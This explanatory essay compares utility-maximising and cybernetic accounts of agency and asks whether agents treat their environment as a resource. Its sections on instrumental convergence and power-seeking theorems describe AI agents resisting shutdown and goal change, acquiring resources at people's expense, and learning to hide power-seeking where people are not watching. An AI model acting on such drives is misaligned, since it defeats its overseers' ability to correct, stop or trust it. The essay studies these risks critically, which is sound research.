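# Goal-directed and cybernetic views of agency: is the environment a resource for the agent?

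## What do the two views of agency disagree about?

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in a way that can be described by a goal. People, animals, companies and some machines are agents in this sense. An agent's environment is everything outside its boundary that interacts with it. The goal-directed and cybernetic views give rather different accounts of what a goal is and how it connects an agent to its environment.

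In one view, the agent is a chooser with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The agent picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this idea its modern form in the 1940s, when they proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four consistency conditions will choose as if maximising the average of some utility function. Economists and game theorists made this their standard model of a decision-maker. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, also encodes an objective by giving a system's actions numerical scores.

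The other account comes from cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. It treats a goal as a relation between a system and its surroundings that the system brings about and maintains. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the field to wartime work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote the founding essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which argued that one can study purpose in machines and in animals by the same method. The field flourished from the late 1940s into the 1960s.

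Critics of the chooser model hold that it reduces everything around the agent to a resource. Whether they are right depends on how the model is interpreted, and people who argue about it often interpret it differently.

### One house, two descriptions

In winter, someone opens a window in a house with a gas boiler and a thermostat set to 20°C. The room cools to 18°C and the boiler comes on.

On the first description, the heating controller can either run the boiler or leave it off. Each option could lead to several outcomes, some likelier than others, such as a warm room and a larger gas bill, a cold room and a smaller bill, or a room that warms up without the boiler because someone shuts the open window. The controller's utility function expresses its goal by ranking these outcomes. The controller runs the boiler because that option comes out best once it allows for how likely each outcome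 is.

Moral philosophers say that a thing has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having only as a means to something else. Suppose the ranking depends only on warmth. Then the gas, the boiler and a closed window have instrumental value, because they matter only as far as they make a warm room more likely. But a utility function could also give points for other things, such as a quiet street or gas left in the ground.

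The second description has a feedback loop instead of a list of outcomes. A sensor registers the room's temperature, the thermostat compares it with the set point of 20 degrees on the dial, and the gap between the two switches on the boiler, which warms the room. This is negative feedback, in which the difference between the actual and the wanted condition drives action that shrinks the difference. The open window is a disturbance, an outside influence that would change the temperature if the system did not act. Heylighen and Joslyn use the same example in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*. They add drafts and changes in the weather, and say the thermostat's task is to minimize the effects of all these disturbances.

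On this account, the goal is a relation between the room and the set point, so turning the dial up to 22 starts the boiler even though nothing in the room has changed. By Heylighen and Joslyn's test, a goal-directed system must also intervene to maintain a state that would otherwise lapse. A deep cellar may stay at much the same temperature all year without any machinery, so it has a stable equilibrium but not a goal.

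Both descriptions predict the same thing for this one evening, but their predictions can differ in other circumstances. If the price of gas trebles, a chooser that considers the bill may let the room cool, while the simple loop keeps firing the boiler at the same temperature as before. Foresight does not separate the two, because a chooser could warm the house ahead of a frosty night, but a feedback system can also act on a prediction. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed a cat that runs toward where a mouse is about to be as a feedback system, and they remarked that predictive machines of this kind were already easy to find.

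Both descriptions need a boundary around the agent, and in the house it can be drawn in several places. If the agent is only the thermostat on the wall, the boiler belongs to the environment. If the agent is the thermostat, boiler and radiators together, the environment starts at the air of the room. If it also includes the householder who turns the dial, the agent itself chooses the set point. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the observer chooses the boundary, that nearly all agents have several plausible ones, and that the choice can change some things that matter, such as which way of acting is best.

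The anthropologist Gregory Bateson had come to a similar view from within cybernetics in *Form, Substance, and Difference* (1970). He imagined a blind man tapping his way along a street with a stick and asked whether the man's mind stops at the handle of the stick or at its tip. He answered that it depends on what one wants to explain. An explanation of the man's walking has to include the stick and the street, but an explanation of his eating lunch can leave out the stick. Standard models of rational action mostly treat the agent "as though it is cleanly separated from its environment" (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). This matters to a dispute about resources because where the line between agent and environment is drawn determines what could count as a resource.

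### Three questions in one dispute

People who disagree about the two views may be disagreeing about how to describe an agent, how it works inside, or how it ought to treat its environment. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

As a description of agents, the utility view is modest because it concerns only patterns of choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions behaves as if it were maximising something, whatever goes on inside it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise describes the classical rational agent as one that acts as though it has beliefs and preferences and maximises expected utility. Levine's example of an agent with circular preferences gives a reason to expect such patterns in the world. The agent will pay to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A again, which leaves it with what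 it started with and less money. Competition should tend to eliminate such agents.

Cyberneticians make a similarly modest claim. They look for a variable that stays stable when a disturbance should have changed it, and for the action that cancelled the disturbance. Rosenblueth and colleagues called their method behaviouristic, meaning that it relates an object's inputs to its outputs and omits the structure in between. They distinguished it from what they called functional study, which examines that structure. They thought that machines and organisms look alike when studied behaviouristically but deeply different when studied functionally.

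Claims this weak may be too easy to satisfy. Abel and colleagues observe that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock can be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. The utility version has a similar problem, because a function that gives every outcome the same number makes every action equally good and so fits any behaviour.

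Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from such difficulties that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system and cannot be objective. Even without accepting this strong conclusion, one can accept that descriptions should be compared by how useful they are, and that two can be useful at once. For example, an economist can model a household's gas consumption with a utility function while a heating engineer models the same house as a feedback loop, without either being mistaken.

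The strong utility claim is that an agent actually contains stored beliefs, a ranking of outcomes, and a procedure that uses them to compare actions. A chess program that scores positions and searches many moves ahead comes fairly close. For most agents, the claim is hard to defend in its pure form because updating beliefs exactly and searching every possible future would take unlimited computing power. Levine considers this a serious drawback of the classical picture. Levine also notes that AI systems often do not adopt the training reward as their own objective, especially when the conditions of use differ from those of training.

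The corresponding cybernetic claim is that the working parts form a circuit. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, a first-hand account of the field's beginnings, describes how organisms and machines came to look like one problem of "signals in closed paths", in which information travels around the circuit and energy is irrelevant.

One relevant test, from Levine, is to wire the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat increases its output, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat increases its output again. To keep succeeding after such a change, an agent would have to keep track of which device does what.

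Levine also sets out a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes the point precise in a simplified setting. The agent learns which change has been made, and the observer knows the agent's utility function. If the agent does nearly as well as possible across a wide enough range of changes, the observer can work out an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility from its behaviour alone. So a bare feedback loop and an agent with a model of the world differ in what they can achieve. But the theorem doesn't establish how the agent represents the model, or whether it does, and a regulator with a good enough model somewhere in its circuit could presumably perform as well.

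The dispute is most heated over how agents ought to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality holds that a decision-maker "ought" to maximise expected utility. But this "ought" concerns how well means serve ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents it as part of a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside which desires are appropriate and takes desirability to mean desirability according to the agent. Someone who loves a forest for its own sake and someone who wants it for timber can both meet this standard.

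Critics reply that the model is still slanted. Bateson thought that people who see themselves as outside the things around them will come to regard the environment as theirs to exploit. Another concern is based on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

Bateson's own alternative started from the organism's dependence on its environment. He argued that an organism that destroys its environment destroys itself, so the unit that survives is the organism together with its environment. This is a reason to care for the environment, but only to the extent that the organism depends on it, and many feedback systems fit the cybernetic description without giving any such reason. A thermostat, for example, holds the room at 20 degrees however much gas the boiler burns. Concluding that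 the surroundings deserve care because a goal is a relation with them requires a further premise about value. Concluding that an agent treats everything as a resource because it ranks outcomes also requires a further premise, about what the ranking covers.

### The word "goal-directed"

Cyberneticians also call their view of agency "goal-directed", so the term doesn't distinguish the utility view from theirs. Heylighen and Joslyn define cybernetic systems as systems that have goals, and they consider the explanation of goal-directedness probably the most important innovation of cybernetics.

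AI researchers often define goal-directedness in terms of utility instead. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function predicts its decisions well. A mouse that heads persistently for the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* has a looser definition, which requires only that the agent prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, as summarised in Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents and Multi Agent Systems* (2024), lists "goal-based" and "utility-based" agents as separate classes. A working thermostat is goal-directed for Heylighen and Joslyn, and arguably for MacDermott and colleagues too, since assuming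 that it optimises for a room near 20 degrees predicts its switching very well.

From here on, "goal-directed" covers both views, except where a named author uses it more narrowly. To distinguish them, "utility maximiser" means an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility, and "regulator" means a system that keeps one or more variables near a set point despite disturbances.

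The two views are models, and one system may fit both. Heylighen and Joslyn allow a goal to be a "fitness" function that grades every state, in which case control becomes continual maximisation. Levine compares the utility maximiser with an "active predictor", a model from neuroscience in which an agent acts to make its observations match those it expects and prefers. For example, a creature that expects a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. This looks much like regulation, but Levine shows that part of the model translates directly into utility terms.

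The discussion below first covers why a utility maximiser might treat its environment as a resource, what the critics object to, what cyberneticians mean by a goal, and how agent and environment shape each other on their account. It then covers the translation between the two views, whether regulators exploit their environments too, how AI agents with bounded goals behave, and the consequences for design.

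## Why might a utility maximiser treat its environment as a resource?

A utility maximiser picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For a single choice, the average for an action a, known as its expected utility, is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over every possible outcome.

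Suppose an agent owns a small wood and can either fell it or leave it standing. Felling earns 10 units of money. Leaving it earns nothing, and there is a one-in-ten chance that a storm will flatten the trees. If utility is simply money, felling has a utility of 10 and leaving has a utility of 0, so the agent fells the wood. If utility is money plus 20 points for a standing wood, felling still has a utility of 10, but leaving has an expected utility of 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the agent leaves the wood alone. Only the utility function differs between the two cases.

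When one choice leads on to another, researchers generally use a Markov decision process. This has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, however the agent got there.) A reward function R gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there if it always acts as well as possible:

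V(s) = R(s) + γ × [the highest figure, over all actions a, for Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

The best action in a state is the one with the highest value. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and it is optimal if it always picks the best one.

The transition function T describes the environment, including soil, storms, timber merchants and neighbours, by specifying which states each action leads to. The reward function R then assigns a number to each state. This does not make the environment a resource, because R can give a high number to every state in which the forest stands or the neighbours are well. But R can only give different numbers to states that the model distinguishes. If the states record money but not trees, no reward function defined on them can favour trees.

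So the case for expecting exploitation needs more than the definition, starting with the observation that some things are useful for almost any goal.

### The chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. Suppose the robot's utility function counts only games won against good players. The robot would win no more games if someone unplugged it, so maximising utility favours preventing that. It also favours resisting a change of goal to include draughts, because the robot would then play less chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, applies the same reasoning to resources: if the goal is good chess and more resources help, the robot should try to get them. The reasoning also covers copying itself and improving its algorithms.

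Nobody programmed these subgoals into the robot. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) calls them "drives" and describes them as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. A utility function that gave weight to other people's property would be one such contradiction, but the chess robot's function gives weight only to chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the general thesis of instrumental convergence. He argued that some instrumental values would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it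 suggests an inner urge. His example was filing a tax return, which is useful to people with many different goals even though they have no drive to do it.

Bostrom paired this with a claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that a very intelligent agent might care only about calculating the decimals of pi. Without something like that claim, one could hope that any agent intelligent enough to take over its surroundings would also have the wisdom not to.

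Bostrom argued that an agent with mature technology could convert matter and energy into nearly anything, including computers, backups and defences. Acquiring these resources could also become very easy, since a single self-reproducing space probe might be enough to start settling a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to collect materials from elsewhere, to build computers that plan for the planet and defences that protect it. Bostrom thought that a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips might not stop this, because the agent could always use more resources to check its count. He applied the argument to people in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

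Bostrom also set out conditions under which the conclusion fails. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to gather or use materials. Rivals of similar power may already have taken everything within an agent's reach, and Bostrom admitted that strategy between such agents is poorly understood. He also allowed that promoting human welfare might sometimes be the best way for an agent to achieve its goals, but an agent that behaves well only for that reason will stop as soon as it expects another approach to work better.

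### A universe made of bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a small mathematical universe to check this reasoning in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The universe consists of separate regions, each in some state, and the agent acts in every region at every step. Some actions use resources and some produce them. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions' final states. The agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region, and then anything it does there is purely instrumental.

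Their main theorem concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. Suppose the agent can act there in a way that produces resources and replaces whatever it used, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. Suppose also that these resources would let the agent do better in the other regions than it possibly could without them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. A further theorem extends the result to an agent that cares a little about the region. If the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most Δ to the agent, and the extra resources are worth more than Δ elsewhere, the agent still takes them.

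The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected the theorems to seem trivial to readers who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. They also give a more vivid example, the "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits and the agent's utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an unusable X, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1.

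Suppose an agent gives no weight to a region that reads 1001 but does give weight to another that reads 0000. Its best plan is to burn all four bits of the first region and use the energy to turn 0000 into 1111. Anyone living in the first region who valued the pattern 1001 would lose it.

Giving the region some weight doesn't necessarily save it. Suppose the row 1001 is now the whole universe and the agent wants as many 1s in it as possible. It burns one of the 0s and uses the energy to flip the other, which leaves 1X11. The agent cares about the region, but not about the same thing as the residents. A utility function that gave a large enough bonus to the exact pattern 1001 would protect it, and the theorems are consistent with that. They show that an agent will exploit whatever its utility function ignores or undervalues if doing so increases its utility.

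Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer several objections. Frank Tipler had suggested that powerful agents would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant, but an agent can take the resources here as well as those elsewhere. An argument that it would spare the Earth has to show that stripping the planet uses more resources than it yields, and each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Others had argued that trade and cooperation are convergent goals too. In the model, this is true as long as trading brings in more than taking, which is a reasonable assumption for agents that are not much stronger than their trading partners.

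The model makes strong assumptions: the agent always finds the best strategy, it stands outside the universe on which it acts, and regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources. Because of the last assumption, wrecking one region never damages another, so Bateson's argument that an organism which destroys its environment destroys itself does not apply. If the regions depended on each other, the maximiser would have instrumental reasons for restraint, but only to the extent of that dependence.

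### What "most reward functions" means

The Bit Universe shows what happens when a utility function leaves something out. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead removed the reward function from a decision process and worked out which actions would be optimal across all the reward functions that could replace it.

They wanted a measure of how well placed an agent is to achieve a range of goals. Someone with money can pursue many goals, and someone in chains can pursue very few. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

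POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s; R) − R(s)]

Here V(s; R) is the value of state s to an agent that acts optimally for the reward function R, and E is the average over some probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot influence. The factor in front stops POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has high POWER if an agent that starts there could do well on average across these reward functions.

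For example, an agent stands at a fork. Going left takes it to room A, and going right takes it to a hall from which it can choose room B, C or D. It can never leave a room once it enters, and it doesn't discount the future, so only the room it ends up in matters.

If each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each room has a one-in-four chance of having the highest reward. Left is optimal only if that room is A, so right is optimal for three quarters of reward functions. The POWER of room A is the average of a single draw, which is 1/2, and the POWER of the hall is the average of the highest of three draws, which is 3/4. Another continuous distribution, the same for every room, would change the POWER figures but not the three-to-one odds. Impatience would change the odds. An agent that cares only about its next state compares room A with the hall itself, and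 if the hall's reward comes from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be better.

All this depends on the distribution. If all the probability is on a reward function that favours only A, left is always optimal. Turner and colleagues deal with this by counting rearrangements of a reward function. For example, if a reward function gives the four rooms 10, 5, 2 and 1, these numbers can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. Room A gets the 10 in six of them, and right is optimal in the other 18. The full definition also rearranges the rewards of the fork and the hall, but the proportion stays the same if all six numbers are different. A reward function together with all its rearrangements is called an "orbit". When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for most reward functions, they mean that in every orbit at least as many members count for it as against it.

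The proof relies on a symmetry of the environment. Swapping the rewards of rooms A and B turns any reward function that made left strictly better into one that makes right strictly better, and different functions stay different after the swap. The functions that favour left therefore can't outnumber those that favour right. The same argument works whenever the possibilities on one side include a relabelled copy of the possibilities on the other. In general, the theorem guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favour the side with more options as favour the other side. The three-to-one margin is specific to this example.

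Shutdown resembles room A. Modellers often represent it as a state that the agent can never leave, and Turner and colleagues show that agents which maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid such a state if several other lasting outcomes are available. In their Pac-Man example, the game ends on a fixed final screen when a ghost catches the player, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Survival is therefore optimal for most reward functions on the game's states, even though most of them look nothing like Pac-Man's actual scoring.

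It is less clear that the theorem predicts exploitation. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a robot crosses a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase reduces the robot's options, so optimal policies tend not to break it straight away. An agent that keeps its options open may therefore preserve much of its environment, at least for as long as it might want it. The vase still has only instrumental value, which critics of the model object to, but the robot isn't using it up.

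Seeking POWER is not always optimal either. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent choosing between two states. It can reach three lasting outcomes from the first state, but only two of those three from the second. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ close to 1, the first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. Yet going to the second state is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because going through the first is a detour unless the agent wants the outcome it can reach only from there.

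The step from keeping options open to accumulating resources is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues think that far-sighted optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they do not yet understand formally when POWER-seeking disempowers others. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents usually cannot observe the full state in real tasks, and that they have not proved that superintelligent AI agents would seek power.

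### From a tendency to a prediction

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to Bostrom's inference from the claim that something would help an agent reach its goal to the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that supporting fears of catastrophe requires a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

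A defender of the utility model can accept the bank example. Thorstad's utility function, if he has one, includes terms for fairness and for other people, and the theorem about agents that care a little applies only when the gain outweighs what they care about. The disagreement is then about which utility functions agents are likely to have, and instrumental convergence was attractive largely because it seemed to make that question unimportant.

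Choosing an agent's goals at random keeps assumptions about them to a minimum. Gallow does this in *Instrumental Divergence*, using decision theory, and finds some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards preserving one's own desires. The second finding agrees with Bostrom. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options, but doubts whether this gives agents a reason to disempower people. A world with fewer agents has fewer options, and a bias towards keeping options is not a bias towards making them as secure as possible.

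*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis. It accepts that the existing theorems assume too much about goals, in particular that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards for separate moments. This assumption excludes goals that concern the whole course of events, at least without a richer list of states. The paper still defends the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal. It defines several kinds of power and three strengths of convergence in a more abstract framework, and argues that each kind of power is convergent to some degree. It also cites Sharadin as a sceptic about such arguments in general.

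Thorstad's most inventive objection is to the counting. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it might count sheep. In the fork example, this means replacing room A with ten connected rooms. If all thirteen rooms have independent rewards, going left is now optimal for ten thirteenths of reward functions, or about 77 per cent. The reasoning used to predict that agents would resist shutdown now implies that most agents would choose Dreamland.

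If defenders accept this, the danger has an easy fix. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are nearly alike and so value them nearly alike, they give up the counting argument, because the number of states no longer determines the result. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, and it seems right. Hardly any goals depend on whether an agent has counted 412 sheep or 413, while many depend on differences between states of the world outside a shutdown computer. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* uses a sense of "most" that fits this better, calling a strategy convergent if it is best for most goals that have a compact description. Under this definition, most goals no longer favour Dreamland, but the proof no longer works either, since swapping the rewards of two states can turn a simple goal into a complicated one.

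The other main objection is that an agent's goals aren't chosen at random. Thorstad takes one of Turner and colleagues' small environments and considers an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown. Those rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would give him a robber's values, but he doesn't think he came close to having those. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more criminal rearrangements but doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

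This is a good argument against treating a share of reward functions as a probability. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) replies more directly. It agrees that training shapes an agent's goals and that an agent may not learn to optimise the reward used in training. But many goals would fit the same training. If the agent is equally likely to have any of them, the results about power-seeking still apply when it meets a new situation, under some further assumptions. In the example of the fork, training might settle how the agent behaves on the way there but leave open how it ranks the four rooms. If every ranking is equally likely, going right is again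 optimal three times out of four. Thorstad would presumably reject the assumption that the goals are equally likely, because he argues that as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments, their goals can go wrong in fewer ways, as is the case for people.

Two of the experiments that Thorstad discusses suggest that training can leave an agent with goals that are exploitative without being random. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful, treating a means as an end. In the other, an agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to cut them down as fast as possible. It then deforested its new surroundings, because nothing in its training had made it worthwhile to leave trees standing. Thorstad rightly replies that these were very simple systems and that neither example comes close to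 catastrophe. But the second is a small, real case of an agent that treats a forest as a resource because of what its training rewarded.

Another reason to expect training to favour power-seeking doesn't depend on counting goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that gaining resources or influence often leads to useful results, which trainers reward. Punishing an agent for seeking power openly might teach it to do so discreetly, or where people are not watching closely. This makes one piece of Thorstad's evidence hard to interpret. He told GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could recognise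 what people would find monstrous, which a crude maximiser with one hard-coded goal might not, but an agent that had learned to hide its power-seeking would give the same answer.

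## What exactly is the objection to modelling agents this way?

A utility function can give any weight to a forest or a neighbour, so the formula alone doesn't make either a resource. Critics who still think the model is biased make three arguments, about where the mind is, what counts as a reason, and the assumption that an agent stays the same while the world around it changes. People often conflate these arguments, but they rest on different premises and some are stronger than others.

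### A world with no mind in it

In his 1970 lecture, Bateson traced people's sense of standing apart from the world to the belief that God stands outside creation and made them in his image. If they also claim all mind for themselves, he argued, they will see the rest of the world as mindless and "therefore not entitled to moral or ethical consideration". They will then think of survival as a contest between their own group and everything else, including other peoples, animals and plants.

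The reasoning assumes that only the agent has a mind and that only things with minds deserve moral consideration. Together these assumptions imply that an agent owes nothing to its surroundings. Bateson rejected the first. He counted any circuit as a mind if information travels around it and the system corrects itself by trial and error. When a man fells a tree, the shape of the cut affects his eye, then his brain and muscles, then the path of the axe, which changes the cut. An explanation of the next stroke has to include the whole circuit, so the mental system includes the axe and the tree. Bateson also applied this view to ecosystems and to the ecology of the whole planet, where he saw a larger mind that he compared to God.

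Bateson admitted that he couldn't think this way himself. When he cut down a tree, he still thought that "Gregory Bateson" was cutting it down. He also thought that industrial society's old premises might destroy it within twenty or thirty years, a period that has long passed.

Bateson's second complaint was about attention. *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson, 1972) reprinted two pieces from 1968 on what he called conscious purpose. He argued that purposive thinking runs in a line: D is desirable, B leads to C, and C leads to D, so one can get D by way of B and C. But bodies, societies and ecosystems are full of loops, in which a change to one variable sets off other changes that counteract it. Someone who looks only for what leads to D sees just one part of a loop.

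Bateson used Prohibition as an example. The United States banned alcohol, bootleggers restored the supply, and the police changed to control the bootleggers. He would have expected the bootleggers, and possibly the police, to oppose repeal. He thought medicine had a similar weakness. Doctors pick a disease, work until they have a remedy and move on to the next, which gives them a collection of tricks, some extremely valuable, but little understanding of the body as a self-correcting whole.

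Bateson also retold the story of Eden. In his version, Adam and Eve are two clever apes who stack boxes to reach a fruit, and are so pleased that they start planning everything. Soon the topsoil is gone, some of the plants have become weeds, and Adam blames a vengeful God. But Bateson pointed out that a parable is not data about human behaviour.

The complaint about attention is separate from the moral one, because someone who loves a forest can still ruin it by overlooking a feedback loop. Bateson is criticising agents whose attention is limited and guided by their purpose. This isn't really an objection to maximising utility, since a transition function can include every loop in the world. If spraying insects also starves the birds that eat them, and the insects then come back in greater numbers, a maximiser with an accurate model takes all of that into account. But every real agent has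 limited attention guided by its purpose, so the complaint still holds as a warning about models that leave things out.

The moral argument is weaker. Drawing a line between an agent and its environment doesn't imply that the environment contains no minds. Game theorists routinely model several choosers, each part of the others' environment. Bateson's own view of boundaries allows a modeller to draw the line at the skin for one purpose without being mistaken about where minds are.

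Bateson's remedy has a problem too. If every self-correcting circuit is a mind, then a thermostat, a boiler and a room together make a simple one. Unless we have obligations to a heating system, calling an ecosystem a mind doesn't show that we have obligations to it. Bateson did suggest that more complicated systems are perhaps more worthy of being called mental, but then our obligations would have to depend on complexity, and he would need to explain why they do.

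In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) object to the habit among AI researchers of treating agency purely as a property of an individual. They worry, among other things, that if the public comes to see an AI model as an agent in its own right, the company that built it can shift responsibility onto an opaque neural network. Drawing the boundary around the model alone may be convenient, but it does harm if it makes the company easier to overlook by treating it as part of the environment.

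### Standing-reserve

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger described a similar danger in *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays* but diagnosed it rather differently. His essay on technology, published in 1954, argues that modern people encounter nearly everything as "standing-reserve", meaning stock waiting to be used. He describes things as "ordered to stand by, to be immediately on hand", in a passage quoted in First Things' *Standing reserve*. He called the underlying outlook Enframing. He saw it as a way in which the world shows itself to people, and insisted that it is not itself a machine or anything technological.

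1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) explains the idea by contrasting modern technology, which makes demands on nature, with windmills and traditional farming, which worked in harmony with it. People face such demands too. They have to be productive employees, and even their holidays become a way to recharge so they can be more productive when they get back.

Bateson worried about people who see themselves as minds facing a world of mindless objects. Heidegger thought that even the object eventually disappears into what *The Question Concerning Technology* calls the "objectlessness of standing-reserve", or stock kept on call. An object stands apart from the person looking at it, but this stock does not. So erasing the line between agent and environment, as Bateson recommended, would not remove Heidegger's worry. A manager who thinks of himself, his staff and the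 local river as one integrated system may have put all three on call. Critics have made the related charge that cybernetics is itself a science of control.

Someone who shares Heidegger's worry could also resist the reply that a utility function can include the forest's good, because giving the forest 20 points makes it another item in an inventory, to be compared with everything else. The usual answer is that the number only represents a ranking, not how the agent sees the forest. A person who loves the forest might make the same choices as one who only counts it as an asset.

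That is right about attitudes, but representing an agent's preferences with these numbers still restricts what the preferences can be. One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, called continuity, requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain. Let A be a standing wood plus a small sum of money, B the standing wood alone, and C no wood. The agent must then be willing to accept some extra chance of losing the wood, perhaps a tiny one, in exchange for the money.

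The owner in the earlier example, for whom leaving the wood alone had an expected utility of 18, would fell it if felling had an expected utility of 19. A bigger bonus for a standing wood would raise that threshold. If there were a limit on how much money could matter to her, there might be no sum that would persuade her to sell, but she would still accept some small risk to the wood. An agent that refuses to risk the wood, however small the risk, violates the continuity condition.

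Defenders can reasonably say that sensible people behave this way. Parents accept a small risk to a child's life when they drive to the beach, and nobody concludes that they see the child as stock. So continuity doesn't establish Heidegger's diagnosis. But it does mean that a maximiser would trade anything it values on some terms, which matters if one thinks that certain obligations can't be traded.

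### Reasons to have a goal

Bateson borrowed the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between "I-It" and "I-Thou" relationships. An I-It relationship is the normal one between a person and an inanimate object, but the term also describes relations between people when purpose matters more than love. Bateson thought that someone could conceivably have an I-Thou relationship with a society or an ecosystem. This shifts the objection from where minds are located to what can count as a reason for an agent.

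Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, argue that AI designers cannot make machines act in line with moral values as long as they think of reason as purely instrumental. They start from Stuart Russell's criticism of what he calls the "standard model", in which a machine optimises fixed objectives that people specify. Like King Midas, the designers may get what they asked for and regret it. Russell proposes a machine that pursues people's objectives but is uncertain what they are, which gives it a reason to ask for guidance and let people switch it off.

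Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement but doesn't go far enough, because people sometimes want things that aren't good. In their view, a machine that finds clever ways to achieve pointless ends isn't really intelligent, even if people want those ends. To be really intelligent, it should respond to "normative reasons to adopt ends", which are considerations that make a goal worth having. They don't require it to have free will or moral autonomy in Kant's sense.

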